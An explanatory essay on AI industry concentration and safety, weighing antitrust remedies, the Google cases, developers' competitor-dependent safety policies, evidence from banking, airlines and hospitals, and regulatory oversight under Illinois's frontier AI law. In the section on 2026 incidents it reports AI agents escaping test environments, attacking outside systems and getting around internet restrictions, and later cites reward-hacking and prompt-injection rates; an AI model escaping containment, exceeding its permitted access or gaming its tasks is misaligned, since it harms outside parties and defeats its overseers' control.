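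A third route is the essential-facilities doctrine. The plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls a facility competitors can't reasonably duplicate, and that the monopolist has refused them access it could feasibly provide. Large cloud platforms and foundation models might qualify. But the Supreme Court has never recognised the doctrine, and has warned that forcing a company to share can weaken the incentive to invest.

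Each lawsuit also deals with one company's past conduct, often years later. The companies best placed to sue may prefer not to, because they rent servers or buy chips from the company they would accuse. Narechania and Sitaraman think a specialist agency could learn the technology, write rules for every company, and revise them when the technology changes.

Governments that act in advance have less information. Narechania and Sitaraman respond to this objection with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that governments at first know too little about a technology to regulate it well, but by the time they know enough, its owners may be too powerful to regulate. They add that the basic structure of the AI industry is stable even though the technology changes quickly. Since 2024, that claim has held up well for chips and cloud computing, but less well for models, where new developers have kept entering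 the market.

### Breaking up a company

In the United States, a breakup normally begins with a lawsuit by the Justice Department, the FTC or the states. They have to prove that the company broke the law, not just that it is large. For example, using anticompetitive conduct to maintain a monopoly violates Section 2 of the Sherman Act. If the court orders a breakup, it decides which assets, staff and contracts go to each new company, and supervises the split. Congress could also order a breakup by statute.

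AT&T's is the best-known modern breakup. The company ran most local and most long-distance telephone service in the United States, as well as the factory that made the equipment. The Justice Department sued in 1974 and settled in 1982. On 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven regional "Baby Bells", and kept its long-distance and equipment businesses. The Baby Bells had to give other long-distance companies the same quality of connection as AT&T. Competitors such as MCI and Sprint then took a large part of the long-distance market, and prices fell.

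The breakup separated local telephone service, which looked like a natural monopoly, from a business that could be competitive. It did not create competition for local calls, because each Baby Bell still had a near-monopoly in its own region. Over the next 25 years most of the Baby Bells merged with one another, and one of them bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. A breakup can therefore succeed in one layer of an industry and be reversed in another. An AI company's cloud business may resemble the local telephone network more than its lab does.

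Courts have since been reluctant to go this far. In 2001 an appeals court overturned an order to split Microsoft in two. Narechania and Sitaraman don't list breakups among their tools for AI, although a separation rule would force some companies to sell businesses. They cite the law professor Rory Van Loo, who argues that access rules are not necessarily easier to administer than breakups. A court can finish a breakup, whereas a regulator has to police access for as long as the rule lasts.

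### Separating the layers

A structural separation rule applies to every company of a certain kind, whether or not it has broken the law. Congress could pass such a rule for AI, and Narechania and Sitaraman think agencies might be able to impose some of the tools the two propose under existing law. Narechania and Sitaraman most want to separate cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it. A cloud company would then sell computing power much as an electricity company sells power, with no AI products of its own to favour.

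Structural separation has a precedent in the Hepburn Act of 1906, whose "commodities clause" barred railways from carrying goods they had an interest in. Several railways owned coal mines, and the clause removed their incentive to charge independent mines more for transport or make them wait for wagons.

But the railways got round the rule by owning shares in coal companies. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that merely owning shares in a coal company didn't count as an interest in its coal. The government had to bring further cases against railways that controlled mining companies through shares, and the Court did not order the Reading railway group to dissolve its combination with coal companies until 1920.

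A rule for AI would face the same problem. A ban on full ownership would force Google to give up DeepMind but let Google and Amazon keep their stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft its stake in OpenAI. A ban on any stake would cut the labs off from some of their biggest investors. Legislators could set a limit in between, such as 5 per cent without a board seat, but they would also have to cover revenue shares and exclusive supply contracts.

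A clear separation rule is fairly easy to enforce, because the regulator only has to check what a company owns. But a separated cloud company can still favour some customers or overcharge all of them, so Narechania and Sitaraman would combine separation with rules on access and price.

### Equal treatment, regulated prices and interoperability

Equal-treatment rules let a company own several layers but forbid it from favouring its own businesses. Telephone companies and other utilities traditionally had to file their prices with a regulator, publish them, and charge every customer the published rate. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply similar rules to chip designers and manufacturers while chips are scarce, and to clouds, collections of training data, and models.

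They rank equal-treatment rules second to separation for stopping a company from favouring itself, because equal treatment is much harder to police. A regulator can see that two customers pay the same price, but it is harder to find out whether one waits longer for new chips. The regulator often depends on complaints, which customers may be afraid to make against their supplier. Most utilities must serve everyone, with limited exceptions, and an AI rule could include an exception that lets suppliers refuse reckless developers.

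Price regulation goes further. Regulators often calculate how much revenue a company may collect with a formula like this:

Revenue = operating costs + depreciation + r × capital

The last term gives investors a return, r, on the money they have put in. Take a cloud company with $10 billion of chips and buildings that wear out over five years, operating costs of $1 billion a year, and an allowed return of 10 per cent. It may collect $1 billion + $2 billion + $1 billion = $4 billion a year. If it sells two billion hours of chip time, the regulated price is $2 an hour.

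Rate-of-return regulation, which sets how much a company may earn on its investment, works best when equipment lasts for decades and everyone agrees what it costs. AI chips lose value quickly, and the regulator would have to guess how quickly. If it guessed too low, the company might stop investing. If it allowed a generous return, the company would earn more by building more data centres, which is the opposite of what someone who fears an AI race would want.

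Interoperability rules make it easier to change suppliers. American regulators required telephone networks to connect, so a customer of a small company could call everyone, and later required companies to let customers keep their numbers when they left. *Key Legal Insights from Professor Tejas Narechania*, an interview summary, names the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a model for AI. A common API would be the equivalent of keeping a phone number, because it would let a business move its software from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting it. Common cloud standards could let a developer train a model with one provider and run it with another.

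Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring competitors to improve a shared model through federated learning, in which each company keeps its data on its own computers and sends only what the model has learned from that data. This would reduce the advantage of having the most users. But a common standard can lock in a technology too early, and federated learning requires companies to trust one another's contributions. If reinforcement learning has made user data less important, as Goldstein and Salib believe, the advantage of having the most users is also smaller than it seemed in 2024, and federated learning would do less to help competition.

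The same article also proposes publicly owned AI infrastructure and cooperatives that users own.

### What each tool would do to one company

Suppose a company called Apex designs chips, runs a cloud, trains a frontier model and sells an assistant based on it. Apex is one of five frontier developers, and two of the other four rent chips from it.

| Tool | What happens to Apex | Frontier developers afterwards |
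|---|---|---|
| Breakup between layers | A court turns the lab into an independent company | 5, or 4 if the lab can't survive alone |
| Breakup of the lab | A court divides the lab into two competitors | 6, if both survive |
| Structural separation | Apex must choose between its cloud and its models | 5, or 4 if it closes the lab or sells it to a competitor |
| Equal treatment | Apex charges its own lab and outside labs the same | 5 at first, more if newcomers reach the frontier |
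| Price regulation | A regulator caps the price of Apex's chip time | 5 at first, more if newcomers reach the frontier |
| Interoperability | Customers can move easily between Apex and its competitors | 5 at first, more if newcomers reach the frontier |

Splitting a lab in two is the only one of these tools that directly adds a competitor to the race. It would be an unusual breakup because both new labs could keep a complete copy of the model, though they would have to divide the researchers and chips. They would start exactly level. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is ahead can give up some of its lead to work more safely. Splitting the leader into two equal teams would eliminate that lead and raise the risk of disaster to 100 per cent. The model is crude, but it suggests that splitting the leading lab is the worst form of deconcentration for anyone who fears a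 race.

Separation could accidentally cause consolidation. If Apex had to sell its lab quickly, the most eager buyer might be another frontier developer. A separation law would need to prevent such a sale, through ordinary merger review or by limiting who may buy.

The effect of equal treatment depends on how Apex accounts for its own costs. Suppose a chip-hour costs Apex $1.50 before any return to investors, the same as for the cloud company above, and Apex charges $3. An outside lab that uses 50,000 chips all year buys 438 million chip-hours and pays $1.31 billion. Apex charges its own lab the same price, as the rule requires, but that money stays inside Apex, so the real cost is $657 million, half what the outside lab pays.

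Separation would remove this advantage, because the former Apex lab would actually have to pay the $1.31 billion. A regulated price of $2 would lower every lab's bill to $876 million, but a lab that still spent $1.31 billion would get about 50 per cent more computing power. An antimonopoly scholar would welcome this, while a safety researcher might worry about what the labs did with the extra computing power.

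### The Google cases

The nearest real test of these tools is *United States v. Google*. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive distribution agreements (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

In its *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Closing Argument* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice asked for a partial breakup of Google. The company would have to sell its Chrome browser, stop paying for default placement, share data, and supply search results and advertisements to competitors. The government also wanted the remedies to cover generative AI, which had hardly featured in the case when it began in 2020.

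The court chose something closer to access rules. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) reports that the final judgment of December 2025 set up a six-year programme without a forced breakup. Google has to share some search data with qualified competitors, and a technical committee helps oversee the judgment, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies*. The limits on Google's contracts also cover its AI apps, but Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) calls them modest. The judgment does not change who owns DeepMind or how many companies develop frontier models.

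Both sides appealed. Google argues that people use its search engine because they want to, and that the court failed to account for rapid innovation and strong competition (Mulholland 2026, *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*). The government wants the appeals court to consider banning payments for default placement (Perlman 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). In August 2026, academics, advocacy groups and competitors supported the government, calling the remedies "relatively modest" and saying they left Google able to dominate both search and AI (Koenig 2026, *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*).

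Koenig (2026) reports in *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* that Google and the Justice Department jointly asked in October for a hearing as early as 9 December. Even that date would be more than six years after the case began in 2020. The AI industry barely existed then and has since gone through several generations of models. The delay illustrates why Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance.

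The case also shows that an access remedy leaves much to be settled after the judgment. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that the parties are already arguing over what the judgment requires, and that Google says enforcers are demanding measures the court never imagined. A sale of Chrome would have raised its own problems, such as finding a suitable buyer, but it would not have required the court to supervise Google's dealings with competitors in the same way.

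A second judge, in a separate case in Virginia about advertising technology, rejected the government's request to break up Google and ordered the company to open up its systems instead (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). Both courts had found against Google but wouldn't order it to sell a browser or an advertising business, so a court seems unlikely to divide a frontier lab that faces close competitors and hasn't been found to have broken the law.

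### Partnerships and mergers

Antitrust authorities have also examined partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had gained shares in the labs and certain rights to be consulted, and the labs had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for labs to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

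A separation rule could end such partnerships, while an equal-treatment rule would leave the investments in place and forbid special terms. The equal-treatment rule is less drastic, but an investor that owns a large part of one lab will still want that lab to beat the others.

Layers are easiest to separate during merger review, because the companies have not yet combined. Under the Clayton Act, the agencies can sue to block a deal that may substantially reduce competition, or accept it on conditions. For Nvidia and Hugging Face, a reviewer would ask whether Nvidia could make models work worse on other companies' chips or learn its competitors' plans from what they upload. An agency could also make Nvidia's promise to leave the site open enforceable. For SpaceX and Cursor, an equal-access rule for models might have required OpenAI to keep supplying Cursor after the sale.

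But merger review can't break up companies that grew from within. Google built its own chips and cloud. It did buy DeepMind, but in 2014, long before most people saw DeepMind as a frontier developer.

### Scale, cost and China

The usual objection to separation is that integrated companies work better. Google's AI chips are the most inconvenient example for antimonopoly scholars. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google challenged Nvidia's near-monopoly by expanding into chips, so a rule that kept cloud companies out of the chip business would have protected Nvidia. Narechania and Sitaraman partly accept this. They would let a company run both chip and cloud businesses for now, but would separate both from models and applications and use access rules to deal with any abuse.

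Others argue that early intervention will slow innovation. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) argues that the fear of large platforms using their data to monopolise generative AI is overstated, and warns that pre-emptive antitrust action could itself reduce competition. Goldstein and Salib draw on work by economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from what they invent. Goldstein and Salib think the AI frontier may already be close to that point, with about four leading companies and many others just behind.

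Narechania and Sitaraman reply that powerful suppliers also discourage innovation, because nobody wants to invest in a product that a cloud company can copy. They cite the early internet, where applications flourished under rules that separated the companies that carried data from those that built applications. The two arguments concern different layers, since price controls on models could well reduce spending on new models, while access to clouds could encourage new applications. Both sides count faster innovation as a benefit, although Goldstein and Salib say they are "very sympathetic" to slowing AI because of existential risk, a question they leave out of their essay. Anyone who wants slower AI development may see a drop in frontier spending as a reason to support price controls.

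The objection about China is strongest against breakups. AT&T took almost two years to carry out its breakup after settling. Chinese labs trail American ones by less than a year on average, so an American lab that lost even a year to reorganisation could fall behind them. But the other American labs would keep working, and separating a cloud from a lab would not destroy any chips. A rule that hit every American lab at once would be riskier, particularly if it also cut them off from their investors. Legislators could reduce that risk by phasing the rule in and letting existing supply contracts run out.

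Sitaraman's case against protecting national champions is about long-run innovation, so it doesn't help much with fears about the next two years. Access rules that impose a duty to serve every customer could also oblige an American cloud company to rent its best chips to a Chinese developer. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to some Chinese companies, so an equal-access law would need an exception for those companies.

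## What do AI companies and other industries show about competition and safety?

Nobody has yet shown directly whether AI developers take less care when they have more competitors. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called direct studies of safety investment in the AI market "currently lacking". The report relied on economic theory and on evidence from other industries, where firms with high fixed costs and low costs per extra customer tend to underinvest in safety when competition is fierce. It added that a company with an unsafe product could lose its users' trust, which might matter more in the long run.

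The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the previous edition's warning about competitive pressure, but its discussion still doesn't estimate how much safety work suffers. It also lists how far companies keep their voluntary safety commitments as an open question. The October 2026 paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that competition doesn't always reduce safety and that its effects have to be established in each setting.

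It would be hard to study directly how competition affects AI developers' safety work. Only about nine developers are near the frontier, and they decide what to disclose about that work. They all face much the same competition, and nobody can observe how a developer such as OpenAI would behave without competitors.

The nearest substitute is a laboratory game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each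 extra round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The interesting results came from an analysis they hadn't planned. The odds of an Unsafe choice were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the opponent had just made one. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely than those who were behind, but this was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. Winners also tended to have made more Unsafe choices than losers.

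This fits the theory that a close race makes people less careful. But every race had exactly two players, so we can't tell what effect a third would have had. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Several developers' safety policies include provisions about their competitors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, originally set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

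Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that promise when it took effect in February. PC Gamer quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic kept that appendix in the July version. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

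This closely resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a developer with a lead can take more safety precautions. It also means a pause was unlikely when the policy was a few months old, because Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch AI's index in July.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

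Clauses like this are another reason the number of developers matters. Suppose each of OpenAI's competitors has a 10 per cent chance each year of releasing a high-risk system without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 19 per cent with two competitors and 57 per cent with eight. One reckless company could then lead its competitors to loosen their own rules, as well as causing harm itself.

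These policies show that developers cite competition as a reason for doing less, but competition is also a convenient excuse. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the change, which its author pushed for. The post says that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making them seem more binding. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that going from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change. We don't know whether Anthropic would have kept its original promise without competitors, since a monopolist also loses money by pausing.

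### Pauses and incidents in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work later that year. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning training and slowed its wider development work, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that it paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also reached outside organisations' systems during tests, and Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meanwhile, Meta and xAI released new models.

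OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, and it shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. So a developer can sometimes slow down even if its competitors don't.

But these pauses were easy compared with keeping the promise that Anthropic had dropped. The summer pauses lasted weeks, covered only some of the companies' work, and followed embarrassing failures that had attracted public attention. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and took the lead on Epoch AI's index, so its two-week pause can't have set it back much. A developer that stopped until it had solved a safety problem might have to wait months or years.

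Developers can also copy one another's precautions. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access to its systems, without waiting for an industry agreement. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that OpenAI said it would do the same. This is a small example of competition raising safety standards. The commitment was probably easier to copy than a pause because giving evaluators access doesn't necessarily delay a release.

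The incidents don't settle which market structure is safer, because several large developers had similar failures while facing the same competition, and there was no monopolist to compare them with. Both sides can still cite them as evidence. Someone who fears a race may say that the developers tested powerful agents in a hurry, while an antimonopoly scholar may say that size and money didn't make them competent. Incident counts also depend on what companies notice and disclose, so a developer with a clean record may be safer than OpenAI, or it may not have looked as hard.

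### Do the leaders behave better than the followers?

If being ahead lets developers do more safety work, the most capable developers should be the most careful. The best available comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, before the July incident and the pauses. The scores use the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The table lists them beside capability scores from Epoch AI's July comparison. The last column gives the grade for current harms, which covers test results, privacy, real incidents and military work.

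| Developer | Capability score | Safety score | Overall grade | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 155.1 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 154.6 | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | 148.9 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | not listed | 0.33 | F | F |

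The two rankings are almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.93 among the eight companies that have both scores (1 would mean an identical order). On this evidence, the leaders behave better, so a merger or exit that removed a follower would probably remove a less careful developer.

But some of the gap may reflect how much companies publish, because the experts rely mostly on public documents. A company with a large policy staff can score well by publishing more. The Future of Life Institute gives its experts background on Chinese law to reduce the bias against companies that publish less. The gap is smaller for current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba score close to OpenAI and above Meta. They both get an F for risk assessment, which depends heavily on what a company reports about its own tests.

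The leaders are also the companies that have retreated from safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had cited competitors as a reason. DeepSeek had not published a safety framework, so it had none to weaken. The leaders do well only relative to other companies, since no company scored above a D+ for its preparations against existential risk.

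AI companies' safety scores haven't collapsed as competition has intensified. Six of the seven companies that also appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had higher scores a year later, although Anthropic's only rose from 2.64 to 2.66. The exception was xAI, which fell from 1.23 to 0.65 and didn't return the institute's survey. Since the winter edition, however, four companies' grades have fallen and only Meta's has risen. The institute changed some indicators between editions, so small changes in scores mean little.

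In December 2026, the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests the models themselves, so it relies less on what companies publish. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

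But Google did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads. Attackers compromised its Gemini 4 Argon model 2.3 per cent of the time and an open-weight Nvidia model 94.3 per cent of the time. A company can therefore be among the best on one kind of safety and among the worst on another, at least across different models. Neither source shows whether the leaders are safer because they are ahead, because they have more money, or because governments and large customers watch them more closely.

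### Banks with more to lose

Other industries offer more data, and banking has the longest-running debate about competition and risk. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tries to explain why American banks had become more fragile. For decades, state and federal rules had limited where banks could open branches and who could compete with them. These rules protected profits, which made a banking licence valuable, and a bank that failed would lose its licence. As governments relaxed the rules, licences lost value.

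Suppose a bank can take a gamble that is equally likely to earn it $100 million or make it fail, and failing would forfeit its future profits. If those profits are worth $150 million, the bank expects to lose by gambling, but if competition cuts their value to $60 million, it expects to gain. Depositors would normally object, but insured depositors get their money back either way, so the deposit insurer bears much of the loss if the bank fails.

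Keeley studied large American banking companies in the 1970s and 1980s and measured market power by comparing what investors thought a bank was worth with the value of its assets on paper. Banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less to borrow from large uninsured lenders, who evidently thought them safer. One weakness is that investors may also value a bank highly because its managers are good, and good managers may avoid bad risks however much competition they face.

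Boyd and De Nicolò (2005) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. They used a mathematical model, so their result doesn't refute Keeley's data. But unlike Keeley, they took into account that a bank with few competitors charges higher interest, and that its borrowers may respond by taking more risk.

Suppose a builder borrows $100 and can choose between a safe project that brings in $120 and a gamble with even odds of bringing in $135 or nothing. At 4 per cent interest the builder owes $104, so the safe project leaves $16 and the gamble leaves $15.50 on average. At 10 per cent the builder owes $110, so the safe project leaves $10 and the gamble leaves $12.50 on average, because the bank takes the loss if the gamble fails. A more concentrated banking market, where banks can charge higher rates, can thus have riskier loans even if the banks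 themselves are cautious.

Later evidence was mixed. *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2006) examined about 2,500 American banks and a panel of banks in 134 countries, and found a higher risk of failure in more concentrated markets. *Bank Competition and Stability* (Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens, 2013) found that the relationship between competition and stability varied widely across countries. Competition increased banks' fragility more where deposit insurance was more generous, as Keeley's argument would predict.

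Keeley's bank keeps its protected profits by staying solvent, so it has a reason to be cautious. But a frontier AI developer's future profits depend partly on staying ahead, so having a lot to lose can also be a reason to hurry. Boyd and De Nicolò's mechanism has a loose parallel in AI. If a dominant developer charged high prices, some customers might switch to cheaper open-weight models, which Gray Swan found were generally easier to manipulate.

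### Airlines with thin profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, asked whether airlines cut corners when money is short. She compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their earlier operating margins, the share of revenue left after running costs. Less profitable airlines later had more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was clearest among the smaller airlines in the group.

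This supports the fear that developers in a price war will spend less on safety, but Rose measured profits rather than competition, and an airline can also lose money because fuel is expensive or demand is weak. A spell of bad management could cause both losses and accidents. Accidents are also so rare that a few can change the results.

The American government stopped controlling airline fares and entry in 1978, and the accident rate kept falling even though airlines competed harder. Aircraft and navigation were improving, and federal safety inspectors stayed in place. So competition may have made some struggling airlines less safe without making flying more dangerous overall. Frontier AI developers have had no equivalent federal inspector who could block the use of a model that failed safety checks.

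Google DeepMind and Meta can both draw on large advertising profits, yet both score below Anthropic on the safety index. This suggests that thin profits are not the main problem in AI. Money may still matter for companies close to running out of it, as Rose found with small airlines.

### Hospitals that could not compete on price

English hospitals provide the best evidence that competition can save lives. From 2006, a reform let patients who needed planned treatment choose between several hospitals, and the government fixed the price of each treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared how death rates changed after the reform in areas with many hospitals and areas with few. Comparing changes gives stronger evidence than comparing hospitals at a single moment, because lasting differences between the areas cancel out.

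Hospital death rates improved more where there was more competition. When the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, was 10 per cent lower in an area, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack were roughly 3 per cent lower, and the hospitals didn't spend more. People having heart attacks don't choose among hospitals, because an ambulance takes them to a nearby one, but the researchers used these deaths as a sign of how well a hospital was run in general. Something else may also have improved care in the cities, where most of the competing hospitals were.

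The same health service had tried competition before, with a worse result. In the 1990s, public bodies that bought care for patients could negotiate prices but had little information about quality. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals facing more competition cut waiting times but had higher death rates from heart attacks. Hospitals improved their prices and waiting times because buyers could see them.

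A formula from the economists Dorfman and Steiner (1954) helps to explain the difference. A company that sets its own price and wants the highest profit will choose its safety spending so that:

safety spending / revenue = Eₛ / Eₚ

Here Eₛ is the percentage of extra sales the company gains from spending 1 per cent more on safety, and Eₚ is the percentage it loses by raising its price by 1 per cent. If Eₛ is 0.2 and Eₚ is 2, the company spends 10 per cent of its revenue on safety. New competitors make it easier for customers to leave over price or safety, so both numbers rise. If Eₚ rises to 4 but Eₛ only to 0.3, the share of revenue spent on safety falls to 7.5 per cent. If customers can judge safety well and Eₛ rises to 0.6 instead, the share rises to 15 per cent.

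When the government fixes the price, the company can't compete by cutting it. The share of revenue spent on safety is then Eₛ multiplied by the profit margin on each sale. With a 25 per cent margin, the same rise in Eₛ from 0.2 to 0.3 increases that share from 5 to 7.5 per cent. Competition helps in this case as long as each sale is profitable and customers respond to safety at all.

### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

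Prices for AI models are not fixed, and customers can judge only some kinds of safety. For faults they notice themselves, such as a coding model deleting files, competition in frontier AI might work as it did among English hospitals after 2006, especially if buyers have good information. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly to create that competitive pressure, and Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes his tracker will start a "race to the top".

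Eₛ is close to zero for protection against a biological attack or a loss of control, and customers will pay for almost none of it, whether there are two developers or nine. A developer will take these precautions only if its leaders care, the law requires them, or it would bear some of the loss itself.

An AI company that caused a catastrophe would bear only a small part of the cost. Suppose a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage. Even if the courts took everything it had, it would pay for only a tenth. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay for the harm it causes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that markets support liability fairly well when a product injures its own buyers or the risks are small, but discipline companies much less when a catastrophe hits people who didn't buy the product.

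Consolidation would affect a company's incentive to be careful in two opposite ways. A larger and more profitable company has more to lose, as the banks in Keeley's study did. But if hospitals and government offices depended on the company, the government might rescue it after a disaster, which would give it less reason to be careful. The *International AI Safety Report* raises this possibility for AI and notes that the evidence from other industries is mixed.

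Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would check their precautions. He wants a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, to cover the few largest of them. Critics of relying on insurers have found cases where insurers underpriced risks to win customers, so competition can weaken safety checks in insurance too.

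## Is a small group of developers easier to oversee or harder to control?

Customers will pay for almost none of the protection against a catastrophe, so most of the pressure on developers to provide it has to come from governments. The number of companies a government has to watch partly determines how well it can apply that pressure. Vipra and Korinek report that AI safety researchers see a small number of developers as easier to monitor, and they agree that a highly competitive market would make monitoring difficult. But they also expect a concentrated industry to capture its regulators more often, which would leave governments less able to enforce safety rules.

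### Fewer companies to inspect

Inspectors who review a frontier model need to test it, read the developer's own results and question the developer's staff. If each review takes ten specialists three months, and each developer releases two models a year, five developers would require 25 full-time specialists. Fifty developers would require 250, and most governments would struggle to hire that many people who understand frontier models. A merger might save less work than this suggests, because the merged company could go on releasing as many models as before. Inspectors would, however, have only one board and one security system to check.

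When there are only a few companies, a government can also tailor its rules to them. Vipra and Korinek suggest it might require developers of the most advanced models to follow a code of conduct or hold a licence, with conditions on safety, prices and service quality.

Illinois took a milder approach with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

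From January 2028, these large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

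Illinois's frontier AI law probably covers only a handful of developers today, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Five large developers would send about 20 risk summaries a year, few enough for officials to read closely. This may change, since Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

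The audits also check only whether a developer followed its own plan. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, says in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) that a developer could follow its plan exactly and still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to assess the risks directly. TechNet, an industry group, thought even the current audits would force private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

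### What the regulator needs from the companies

Officials in Illinois will learn about a developer's unreleased models mostly from the developer's own reports. They will also depend on auditors, who need technical expertise that is most common inside the labs. The law forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. But each developer still chooses and pays its own auditor. If there are five equal clients in the industry, an auditor that offends one of them risks a fifth of its possible business, compared with 2 per cent if there are fifty. A state could solve this problem by assigning the auditors.

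The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also makes each large developer pay a share of the cost of administering the law. If there are few developers, each pays for a large part of its own regulator. The payments are compulsory, though, so a developer can't withhold them to punish an official.

Regulators learn a lot by comparing developers. If four developers each report about ten serious incidents a year and a fifth reports none, regulators have good reason to look more closely at the fifth. With only one developer, they couldn't tell whether ten incidents was a good record or a bad one. Competitors also have a motive to point out each other's failures, and their engineers know where to look.

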